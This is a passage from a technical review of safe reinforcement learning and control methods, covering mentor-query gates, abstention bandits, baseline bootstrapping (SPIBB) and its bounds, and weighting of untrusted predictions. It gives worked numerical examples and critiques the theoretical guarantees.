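The gate relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If x is the current input and x′ an earlier one, using the mentor's action from x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe at x by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant. The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, while the gate limits how much each one can reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

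In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) allow other learning algorithms to replace the learner and set the distance threshold at T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input features. With one feature and a million steps, the threshold is 0.001, so if L is 1, no single mistake can add more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Longer runs need a smaller threshold, because there are more steps on which something can go wrong.

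Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret and query rate shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one feature, halving them takes a run 16 times as long, but with ten features it takes a run about four million times as long.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn a reward as well as survive, in environments that never reset. In its example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no algorithm can tell which is which without trying one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor and local generalisation, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its query rate falls to zero, even if the agent never meets the same situation twice.

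### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help and can only abstain or run an existing policy. The paper treats this as a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice in which the agent sees only the result of the action it took. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. Running the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

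Inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The policy does well at the origin, which represents familiar conditions. Its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can't drop sharply just outside familiar conditions. Regret is the total reward lost compared with making the right choice every time.

Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that this can produce infinite expected regret when very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite. Abstaining also has limits. If every input is very far away, the agent cannot test the policy without risking an enormous loss, but if it always abstains, it may miss a benefit on every round.

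Their algorithm draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards earned in each. Within a cube, the agent runs the policy unless

average reward + margin for sampling error + largest possible variation within the cube < 0.

The margin shrinks as results accumulate. Once the sum falls below zero, the policy must be harmful on average in that cube, and the agent permanently abstains there.

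Inside the ball, the gate must stay open until the evidence shows harm, rather than wait for evidence of benefit, because the agent learns nothing while the gate is closed. The ball limits how much the agent can lose while learning. Over 500,000 rounds its radius is about 13, so if L is 1, the policy's expected loss on any one round is at most about 13 units, which is large for a single round but small relative to 500,000 rounds.

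The expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

up to a constant factor, where σ² describes the noise in the rewards and n is again the number of features. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the missed benefit outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

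It may approach zero very slowly. With ten features, the first term contains T^(11/12), which grows almost as fast as T. The second term shrinks slowly when extreme inputs are common. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, 4.8% of inputs lie outside the ball over 500,000 rounds. Doubling the number of rounds reduces this only to 4.6%.

In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, Liaw and Plaut compared the cautious algorithm with always abstaining, always running the policy, and a standard bandit method that ignores distance when exploring. They report that the standard method performed badly on heavy-tailed Cauchy inputs, while the cautious algorithm limited its regret by abstaining on distant inputs.

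The algorithm needs to know L and the noise level in advance, and a designer may know neither. The model also allows an agent to make up for any single loss if it continues for long enough, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, but a robot that has destroyed itself cannot continue.

### Testing when to hand over control

The mentor theorems describe what happens over very long runs. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), introduces YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"), a benchmark for practical methods. An agent called the novice performs well on its training tasks but has to work on different ones. At each step, a gate decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The gate can return control to the novice after the expert has taken over, which many earlier systems did not allow.

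The designer must build the gate without access to the expert or the test tasks. The gate takes the current situation and the novice's internal state as input, but has no information about how the expert makes decisions. The expert's interventions also change the situations the novice faces later.

The benchmark uses three collections of simulated tasks: navigation puzzles on a grid (MiniGrid), video games (Procgen) and robot manipulation (CLIPort). A gate's score is the reward minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction of the expert's average reward per action, so if the expert alone averages 10 points over 50 actions, the penalty is a fraction of 0.2 points. Danesh and colleagues vary this fraction from 0 to 1 and use the area under the resulting curve of scores, so a gate has to work with both small and large penalties. When the fraction is 1, leaving everything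 to the expert scores about zero.

Choosing between candidate gates is hard without the test tasks, so the team simulates the problem by training a weaker novice on a small number of the training tasks and using the original novice as the expert. They then evaluate the gate that does best with this pair on the real test tasks. The simulation requires an estimate of how badly the original novice will do on the test tasks, and the team left out several environments where they could not make the weaker novice perform badly enough.

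Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training and testing more than 2,600 gates. The methods ranged from asking at random with a fixed probability to detecting unfamiliar inputs and training a gate by reinforcement learning. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a gate trained directly on the test tasks with the real expert. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the simple form of the gates, and found that their simulated selection procedure was not the limiting factor. But the gate trained on the test tasks had information that the others lacked, so better methods might not close the whole gap.

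### Mentors, distances and time to ask

An agent can match its mentor and still be unsafe. If the mentor is 99.99% safe at each step, an agent with zero regret still has a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Their proof also requires the mentor to follow one fixed policy, which a tired operator may not do.

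Goel and colleagues relax a similar requirement in their setting by allowing the recordings from the two environments to come from different experts, provided that some candidate policy closely resembles both. But if even the closest candidate departs from an expert in 1% of episodes, the bounds on stopping and extra cost include a term on the order of 10%.

A useful measure of distance may be harder to obtain than a good mentor. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and a better description of the image would place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to find the nearest earlier case under a suitable description, though it does not need to know L or the full description.

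Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would work poorly for the robot arm. A plastic cup and a thin glass can look almost the same but need very different grips, so the gate would let the arm act when it should ask for help. Moving a lamp changes nearly every pixel and would cause needless questions. Adding features to the description can also require many more questions. If each feature's range is divided into ten, one feature gives 10 cells and six give a million, and the agent may need answers in many of them.

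PQ learning needs no distances, but it needs a batch of test inputs, which may arrive after some decisions have already taken effect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest rerunning an image filter each day so that moderators can remove pictures it let through earlier. A moving machine cannot revise its decisions this way. The mentor algorithms assume that the answer comes before the agent has to act. This is realistic for a surgical robot that can pause, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while its driver takes two seconds to respond.

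## Reinforcement learning that leaves a baseline only where data suffice

A controller with no mentor to ask may still have records of its base policy in operation. Offline reinforcement learning can use these records to learn a better policy without new trials. This suits fields such as crop management, where the effects of a bad policy may take years to appear. The records also provide a simple trust score, the number of times the base policy tried each action in each situation.

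### Why rarely tried actions can look good

Each record contains a state (the situation), the action taken, the reward and the next state. From these records, the learner estimates each action's *value*, the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ of 0.9 means that a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. The learner then picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

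Estimates from a few trials are noisy, and picking the highest one favours overestimates. Suppose 40 actions each succeed 10% of the time and the records contain one trial of each. The chance that at least one trial succeeded is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, and any action whose single trial succeeded has an estimated success rate of 100%. The learner will prefer that action to one that succeeded in 80 of 100 trials. When a task has many steps, the error spreads to earlier actions, because any action that leads to an overrated state is overrated too.

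More data may not solve the problem. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) trained policies to cross a grid of 25 cells. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. The base policy makes some moves so rarely that even large datasets contain only one or two examples. If the only recorded "down" move from a cell slipped upwards, the learner treats "down" as a reliable way up.

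Ordinary offline learning beat the base policy on average, but its results did not improve steadily as the dataset grew. One likely reason is that the learner gave untried actions the lowest possible value, so these actions could mislead it only after the base policy had tried them once or twice.

### Copying the base policy where counts are low

The remedy that Laroche and colleagues propose is *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB. "Baseline" is their name for the base policy. The method has five steps:

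1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Estimate each pair's average reward and the probabilities of the states that follow.
3. For every pair with a count below a threshold N, copy the probability with which the base policy takes that action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.
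5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In an invented example with one state, a robot arm can grip a mug by the handle, the rim or the body. The records cover 50 attempts, and the threshold is 10.

| Grip | Base policy uses it | Recorded successes | SPIBB uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 55% | 14 of 28 (50%) | 0% |
| Rim | 40% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 95% |
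| Body | 5% | 2 of 2 (100%) | 5% |

A policy trained with ordinary offline learning would always grip the body. SPIBB keeps the baseline's 5% probability of gripping the body, because two trials of that grip are too few to justify changing it, and assigns the remaining 95% to gripping the rim.

Suppose the estimates for the handle and rim are right, but the body grip really succeeds only 40% of the time. Two successes in a row would then happen by luck in 16% of datasets. The base policy would succeed 57.5% of the time, ordinary offline learning 40% and SPIBB 68.5%. If the body grip really succeeds 90% of the time, ordinary learning also succeeds 90% of the time and SPIBB 71%, so SPIBB falls 19 points short. The base policy would need about 200 attempts to try the body grip ten times and reach the threshold.

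SPIBB applies this gate to each action separately, so it can improve the policy in a state where one action has too few trials. It applies the gate only before deployment, so the arm does not check counts while it is running.

One variant is allowed to lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not to raise it. If both attempts at the body grip had failed, the variant would stop using that grip, while the standard version would keep using it 5% of the time. No theorem guarantees the variant's safety, but it usually did better than the standard version in the experiments. A base policy tends to avoid poor actions, so the actions it seldom takes are often worth dropping.

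Both versions need the base policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where engineers have to estimate them from the records.

### How many records the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the base policy's by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement.

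S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible value, positive or negative. The last term is the gain that the learner's own model predicts for the new policy. (The main text of their paper prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof places it inside.)

Leaving out the estimated improvement and solving for N gives the count that keeps the loss within a chosen limit ζ:

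N = 32V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ).

For example, a problem might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum value of 1, a failure probability of 0.05 and an allowed loss of 0.1. The first factor is then 32/(0.01 × 0.01) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million records for each state-action pair. Halving the allowed loss quadruples this number, as does raising the discount factor to 0.95.

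The grid in the experiments has 25 states and 4 actions, and Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 100. With N at 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula bounds the loss at 64. No policy can lose more than 2 when values lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches about 20,500.

The guarantee therefore does not establish how safe SPIBB is at the small thresholds people use, and the evidence for its safety there comes only from experiments. The method may still be safe, because the bound has to cover the worst environment of a given size, including ones where any action might lead to any state. In the grid, a move can lead to only a few neighbouring cells.

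A threshold that satisfied the bound would remove all the benefit, because SPIBB would return the base policy unchanged. The largest grid datasets held 10,000 episodes. Even at 100 steps per episode, they would contain a million steps across all 100 pairs, so no pair could reach the required 8.2 million.

Engineers have to choose a threshold in between, which is hard in the offline setting. Laroche and colleagues could compare thresholds by running each new policy in the simulated environment, but an engineer who cannot safely test a policy cannot make that comparison.

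### Results with small thresholds

For the grid, the team generated a new dataset and trained new policies 100,000 times. They reported the average result over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, which shows how poorly the policies can perform when the dataset is unlucky. The base policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6.

In the worst 1% of runs, ordinary offline learning often did far worse than the base policy, sometimes even with very large datasets. SPIBB stayed at or above the base policy, except that the standard version fell slightly below it when the threshold was low and the dataset had only ten episodes. Higher thresholds made SPIBB more cautious, but with a threshold of 20 it still came close to the best possible score on large datasets.

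Two competing methods also responded to uncertainty but had no base policy to copy. One planned for the worst environment consistent with the data. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal. The other subtracted a penalty from the rewards of rarely tried actions. It did very well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning and at 0.004 it kept away from the goal. Caution about unfamiliar actions can thus produce a policy worse than the existing one if the learner has no base policy to copy.

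The quality of the base policy determines how much performance this caution sacrifices. The experiments used random environments with 50 states and base policies of varying strength. When the base policy was only slightly better than random, ordinary learning beat SPIBB on small datasets, on average and in its worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement. When the base policy was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs, and even they fell slightly below the base policy when the threshold was very low.

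Counting works only if the same states recur. In a third experiment, a simulated helicopter had continuous positions and speeds, so no state repeated exactly. Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a sum of similarities. Each record of the same action adds 1 if its state is identical to the current one, less as the distance between the two states grows, and nothing beyond a distance of 1.

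A standard neural-network learner trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did much worse than the base policy, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. With the gate, the learner's average score beat the base policy's at thresholds of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs did so at thresholds of 8 or more. This version has no safety theorem, and its trust score depends on the distance measure, as does the mentor algorithms' check for similar earlier questions.

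A state-action pair's count also doesn't show whether the old records still apply. If the drone's motors were worn, every pair would keep its high count, and SPIBB would rely on outdated estimates.

### Departing in proportion to uncertainty

A fixed threshold treats an action with nine trials like one with none, and an action with ten trials like one with ten thousand. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

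sum over actions of (error of the action × change in its probability) ≤ ε,

where changes count as positive in either direction and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. SPIBB is a special case in which rarely tried actions have an infinite error and all others share the same small one.

In the mug example, if the error is one divided by the square root of the count, it is about 0.2 for the handle, 0.2 for the rim and 0.7 for the body. Moving probability from the handle to the rim uses 0.4 of budget per unit moved, and moving it from the handle to the body uses 0.9. With a budget of 0.18, the policy can shift 45 percentage points from the handle to the rim, or 20 points from the handle to the body. SPIBB would let the policy move all 55 points to the rim but none to the body.

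If the body grip actually succeeds 40% of the time, shifting 20 points to it lowers the arm's success rate by two points, whereas always using it would lower the rate by 17.5 points. The budget therefore limits the damage from a misleading estimate while still allowing the action.

In random environments with a strong base policy, this soft version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It did slightly worse than the base policy only in the hardest case, with the strongest base policies and fewer than 20 recorded episodes. On the helicopter task, it also beat SPIBB, and its results depended less on the exact setting. With the best settings, the worst 10% of each method's runs scored higher than the base policy did on average.

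The proof is weaker than these results. Nadjahi and colleagues show that the loss is at most εV/(1 − γ) if the new policy also meets a strict condition. In every state, its actions must be at least as good on average as the base policy's, according to value estimates for the base policy. Stopping after one round of improvement guarantees this, but the policy then stays short of the optimum on large datasets. Their theorem for the full method instead assumes that uncertainty grows little from one step to the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average error of the base policy's next action may be at most 1.11 times the error of the current one.

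This assumption fails in simple cases. Suppose the records contain 400 trials of an action that always leads to the same new state, and that state is reached no other way. If the base policy then chooses equally among four actions, each has about 100 trials. With a quarter as many trials, each has twice the error of the first action, well over the allowed ratio of 1.11.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) concluded that the claim that the soft method is provably safe does not hold. They developed provably safe versions, but found that these too need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful. A heuristic version performed best in their two benchmarks.

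### A tighter bound

Much of the 8.2 million comes from the term 2^S, which allows for an action leading to any combination of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove this term by splitting each outcome into a chain of yes-or-no questions. For a move with three possible results, the first question is whether it leads to cell 1, and the second, if it does not, is whether it leads to cell 2. The chain gives every result its original probability, but estimating each answer is a simpler statistical problem.

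The logarithm in the formula for N becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). For the 25-state example, this lowers the logarithm from 25.6 to 14.3 and the required count to about 4.6 million. The advantage grows with the number of states, because the old count rises in proportion to that number and the new one rises only with its logarithm. A second method, which calculates the uncertainty of each yes-or-no answer more exactly, reduces the count further.

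The split happens only in the proof, so engineers can run SPIBB as before with a smaller threshold. But for 100 states, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 10% failure probability, the threshold is still over 10 million records per state-action pair, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

They therefore tested the new bounds indirectly. They took a typical small threshold, calculated the loss allowed under the old bound, and found the lower threshold that gives the same loss under the new bounds. On the grid, the policy with the lowest threshold began to beat the base policy with about half as much data. This recovers some missed benefit, but the losses allowed at such thresholds are too large to provide a useful guarantee, so the experiment does not show that the lower thresholds are safe.

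### Combining an engineered controller with a learned one

Before a new policy runs, SPIBB determines where that policy will depart from the base policy. Factories and aircraft often have a working controller that engineers can keep running while a second one learns by acting. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of combining the two controllers on four simulated tasks: flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling water levels in four linked tanks, heating a glass furnace and making a two-legged robot run.

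The engineered controller for the first three tasks is a PID controller, which adjusts a valve or rudder according to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. For the running robot, the engineered controller is a fixed rhythm of leg movements. All five methods build on the same learning algorithm, in which several *critic* networks estimate the value of an action and a policy network learns to choose actions with high estimates.

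Their own method, EDGE, has a gate that scores the engineered and the learned action at every step:

score = lowest critic estimate − κ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate).

The constant κ sets how much disagreement between critics lowers an action's score. The gate runs the engineered action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the engineered action's score minus the learned one's, and τ controls how sharply that probability changes with d.

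Suppose the critics' estimates are 9 and 10 for the engineered action and 8 and 14 for the learned one, with κ = 1 and τ = 3. The engineered action scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the learned action scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the engineered action runs with probability 88%, even though the learned action has the higher average estimate. Scoring both actions avoids the mistake of evaluating only the guidance or only the base policy.

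Berthelot and colleagues test two forms of the gate with each of two scoring rules on the aircraft. The numbers are total rewards after 300,000 training steps, averaged over the middle half of 50 runs.

| Scoring rule | Always run the higher-scoring action | Choose by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Lowest estimate minus disagreement | 5,468 | 6,230 |

Changing either the gate or the scoring rule in the worst combination gives most of the improvement seen with the best one. The remaining differences could be due to chance.

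A gate that always runs the higher-scoring action can leave the critics with stale estimates. While the engineered action scores higher in some state, the gate never runs the learned action there, so no new result can correct the learned action's estimate, even though the learned policy is training on it. Choosing between the actions probabilistically keeps producing new results, but it sometimes runs the lower-scoring action. In a real aircraft, those trials could cause crashes, a risk that learning from recorded data avoids.

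### Results and a decision rule

The main comparison ran for a million steps and included *IBRL*, which always runs the higher-scoring action, and two versions of *JSRL*, which hand over control at a set time. The curriculum version starts each episode with the engineered controller and hands over earlier as training proceeds. The warm-start version uses the engineered controller only during the first part of training. A fifth method always adds a limited correction to the engineered action, so it mixes the two controllers instead of choosing between them.

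| Method | Aircraft | Tanks | Furnace | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered controller alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| Learning alone | −6,099 | 243 | 5,406 | 667 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 239 | 5,413 | 814 |
| JSRL, curriculum | 9,291 | 239 | 5,405 | 818 |
| JSRL, warm start | 9,651 | 237 | 5,409 | 774 |
| Limited correction | 3,211 | 250 | 5,424 | 739 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 243 | 5,416 | 751 |

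No method was best on every task. On the aircraft, four of the five roughly doubled the engineered controller's reward, while learning alone failed badly. The limited correction was too small to overcome the engineered controller's faults. On the tanks, the engineered controller was already about as good as any the team could train, so the same limit gave the best result by keeping the policy close to it.

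Berthelot and colleagues turn these patterns into a decision rule based on the engineered controller's reward as a share of the reward from learning alone, whether a failure can end an episode early, and which disturbances the engineers expect.

| Situation | Use | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 90% or more, no early endings | Limited correction | IBRL |
| Share of 60% or less, no early endings | IBRL or JSRL curriculum | Limited correction |
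| Failure can end an episode | JSRL curriculum or EDGE | Limited correction |
| Engineered controller badly tuned during training | JSRL curriculum or EDGE | JSRL warm start |
| Noisy sensors or biased engineered actions in use | Limited correction | – |

The team derived the rule from the same four tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The warning against IBRL is based on a difference of about four points out of 244 on the tanks, and the effect did not appear on the furnace. On the running robot, the limited correction scored only 12 points lower than EDGE, which the rule does not warn against.

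A recommended method can also fail when the baseline controller is badly tuned. With such a controller for the aircraft, JSRL with a warm start scored −6,590 and EDGE scored −4,745. EDGE did significantly better, but both were far below the 4,766 that the properly tuned controller scored alone. The gate also needs tuning. The best κ was 0.12 for the tanks and 4.05 for the aircraft, and finding it took many full training runs, which is practical only in simulation.

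Berthelot and colleagues say that no learned method beat the existing controller on the tanks or the furnace, so they advise engineers to deploy it directly there. This advice is reasonable for the tanks, where the results are within a few points of each other. It conflicts with their own figures for the furnace, where every learned policy scored about 25% more than the existing controller. That includes the policy learned without the gate, so the furnace results show a benefit from learning but almost none from the gate.

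## Giving unreliable advice partial weight

Most of the gates described so far either apply the guidance or block it. When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, a controller can also go part of the way:

action = base action + λ × (guided action − base action).

The trust parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the guidance gets. At 0 the base policy runs alone, as with a closed gate, and at 1 the guidance takes over. If the base policy would steer 2 degrees and the guidance 10, a λ of 0.25 gives 4 degrees. Two similar methods are soft baseline bootstrapping, which moves a limited amount of probability between actions, and Sun and Cheng's diffusion gate, which opens gradually.

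### A drone in the wind

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) analyse this idea for a standard control problem in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus an outside disturbance, and the costs are squares of the state and the action. The guidance is a forecast of the disturbances from a model of unknown accuracy. They call their method λ-confident control.

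The smallest case has a single number as its state. Suppose a drone tries to hover over a point. Its offset from the point is x, its correction is u and the wind's push is w, so

next x = x + u + w,

and each step costs x² + 2u². For these costs, the best policy without a forecast is u = −x/2, which undoes half of the offset at each step. If the forecast is a steady push of ŵ, λ-confident control uses

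u = −x/2 − λŵ.

In a steady wind, the offset settles at 2(w − λŵ) and the correction at −w, so the cost per step is 2w² + 4(w − λŵ)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from weighting the forecast badly. The table gives the cost per step when the true push is 1.

| Forecast push | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
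| 10 | 6 | 66 | 326 |

Giving a forecast half weight provides most of the benefit when the forecast is correct and does far less damage than full weight when it is wrong. A wrong forecast at half weight can still lead to much worse results than using no forecast.

### Consistency and robustness

Li and colleagues measure performance by the *competitive ratio*, the controller's cost divided by the cost of the best controller that knows every disturbance in advance. A controller is β-*consistent* if this ratio is at most β when the forecast is perfect, and γ-*robust* if it is at most γ however wrong the forecast is. In the table, the best possible cost is 2. Giving the forecast full weight yields a ratio of 1 when the forecast is perfect, but the ratio has no upper limit when the forecast is bad. Giving it zero weight yields a ratio of 3 in every row.

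For any system of this kind, Li and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

1 + 2h × min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }.

OPT is the best possible cost, and h and C are constants of the system. The forecast error ε is a sum of squares that gives more weight to errors that affect the control action more, and W is the same sum for the forecasts. In the first expression, λ²ε is the cost of acting on errors and (1 − λ)² is the cost of underusing good advice. The second expression limits the damage when ε is very large, but only if the forecasts are bounded. Even at a λ of 0.1, a forecast push of 100 would add 324 to the drone's cost per step, so a designer should discard or cap absurd forecasts before weighting them.

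The formula describes how the ratio changes with λ better than it predicts the ratio itself. For the drone at λ = 0, the constants in the proof give a limit above 65, while the actual ratio in a steady wind is 3.

The same paper analyses a hard gate that follows the forecast until its accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores it permanently. With a tiny threshold, this gate is 1-consistent and almost as robust as the best controller that uses no forecast. But if the drone's forecast is 1% too high, the gate soon stops using it, and the cost per step rises from 2.0004 to 6. Consistency and robustness measure performance only with perfect forecasts and the worst ones, so a gate can do well on both measures and still fail to benefit from any forecast in between.

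### Learning the weight online

The best λ depends on the forecast's accuracy, which the designer usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues' self-tuning version therefore chooses, at each step, the λ that would have given the lowest extra cost so far. For the drone, this is

λ = Σ η(w)η(ŵ) / Σ η(ŵ)²,

where the sums run over past steps. For each step, η(w) adds up the pushes from that step to the latest one, counting each push half as much as the one before it, and η(ŵ) does the same for the forecasts. This is ordinary least-squares regression of the actual wind on the forecast wind.

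If the wind pushes by 1 and the forecast is always 2, the formula gives a weight of 0.5, which corrects the exaggeration completely. If the forecast is always −1, the formula gives a weight of −1. The controller would then invert the forecast and reach the lowest possible cost, because a forecast that is wrong in a predictable way is as informative as a correct one. The theorem covers only weights from 0 to 1, so a designer who wants its guarantee has to ignore such a forecaster.

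The self-tuning controller's ratio is at most

1 + 2hε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation.

As the error ε grows, the middle term levels off at 2h/C, the value for a controller that ignores the forecast. The last term grows with the square of the *variation*, which measures how much the disturbances and forecasts late in a run differ from those at the start. The proof also requires that the forecasts do not shrink to zero over time.

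In simulations of a robot following a curved path and of a charging station for electric cars, the learned weight did nearly as well as the best fixed weight at each level of forecast error. The learned weight also worked well for balancing a pole on a cart, although that system is nonlinear and the controller used a linear approximation.

Distribution shift mid-run is a harder test because it makes the variation large, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose then. Suppose the drone's forecast is correct for 90 steps, and then the wind reverses while the forecast stays the same. Ten steps later, λ is still about 0.8 because the formula weights old and new steps equally. Following the forecast at this weight now adds about 13 to the cost per step, while ignoring it would add 4. Using only recent steps would make the weight react faster but also make it noisier.

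### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

In λ-confident control, the drone's response to its offset x is −x/2 whatever weight the forecast gets, so a bad forecast can push the drone off target but can't make it unstable. This guarantee doesn't hold when the advice comes from a complete learned controller, which has its own response to the state.

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and both should be zero. One controller turns (x, y) into (4y, 0), and the other turns it into (0, 4x). Each is stable and reaches (0, 0) within two steps from any starting point. If the system averages their actions equally, the next state is (2y, 2x). Starting from (1, 1), both numbers double at every step and pass 1,000 after ten. Each controller works by setting one of the numbers to zero, which the average doesn't do.

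*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is a general problem. Although the paper is about nonlinear systems, its theorem covers linear ones with at least two dimensions and as many independent controls as dimensions. For almost any first controller and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, some stable second controller makes the weighted average unstable. The exception is a first controller that shrinks the whole state by one common factor. Such a controller is safe to average with any stable controller. (The theorem's wording excludes only a factor of zero, but its proof excludes the others too.)

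A hard gate can have the same problem. If it alternates between the two controllers at every step, (x, y) becomes (4y, 0) and then (0, 16y), so the state grows faster than it does under the average of the two. If the gate keeps either controller for two steps in a row, the state returns to zero. A gate that can open at any step may therefore need a minimum time between switches.

### A weight that only falls

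The remedy in the 2022 paper combines the learned controller with a base policy, a standard controller designed for a linear approximation of the system. It starts with full weight on the learned controller and only reduces that weight. At each step, the new weight is the lower of a learned estimate and the previous weight minus a fixed amount α. With α at 0.01, the base policy has sole control after at most 100 steps, unless the state reaches its target exactly before then.

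Li and colleagues prove that the state then shrinks exponentially in the long run, even if the learned controller is poor. The proof requires the linear approximation to be good enough. The difference between the true system and the approximation must be zero at the target, and it may not change too quickly as the state changes. The limit on this rate of change is

(1 − ρ)/(c(1 + k)),

where k is the strength of the base policy's response, and ρ and c describe how quickly errors die out under it. For the drone, ρ and k are both 0.5 and c is 1, so the limit is one third. A bound on the competitive ratio also requires the learned controller to be close to optimal in every state. In λ-confident control with a known linear model, the ratio has a limit however bad the advice is.

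A system that is stable in the long run can still reach a dangerous peak. In the two-number example, suppose the controller that produces (0, 4x) is the learned one and its weight falls by 0.1 per step. If the state starts at (1, 1), one of the numbers reaches about 380 before the base policy brings the state back to zero. Under the base policy alone, neither number would have exceeded 4. The learned estimate might cut the weight sooner, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

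In their main test on real data, Li and colleagues used records from May to August 2019 to train a controller for charging electric cars. They then tested it on later periods, including some when the pandemic had changed when people charged their cars. The table gives average total rewards.

| Test period | Learned controller alone | Falling weight |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 |
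| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 |

The mixed controller earned 7% less while conditions resembled the training data, then 10% and 27% more after conditions changed. The comparison doesn't include the base policy alone, so the later gains might come from mixing or simply from relying less on an outdated controller.

### Teachers that are worse than their students

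While a system is still learning, advice can also teach it. Blocking a helpful suggestion then deprives the learner of a lesson as well as a better result on the current attempt. Too much help is also a problem, because the learner practises in situations that it would not reach alone.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, study a fixed controller, the teacher, that can take over from a student during training. Here the student is the base policy and the teacher's action is the guidance. They compare two gates:

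- An *action-based* gate opens when the student's choice differs too much from the teacher's.
- A *value-based* gate opens when the student's action would lower the expected total reward by more than a tolerance ε, assuming that the teacher drives from then on.

Suppose the student tries to overtake a slow car, but the teacher would always stay behind it. The action-based gate blocks every attempt, so the student never learns to overtake. The value-based gate allows the first move into the next lane if that move lowers the estimated value only slightly, even when the teacher would then drop back behind the slow car. With a tight tolerance, this gate could still block a good plan, because its estimate assumes that the cautious teacher will carry out the rest.

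With the value-based gate, the total reward during training is at least the teacher's minus

(1 − β)ε/(1 − γ),

where β is a weighted intervention rate and γ is the discount factor. With β at 0.2, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the shortfall is at most 8. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so this guarantee is informative.

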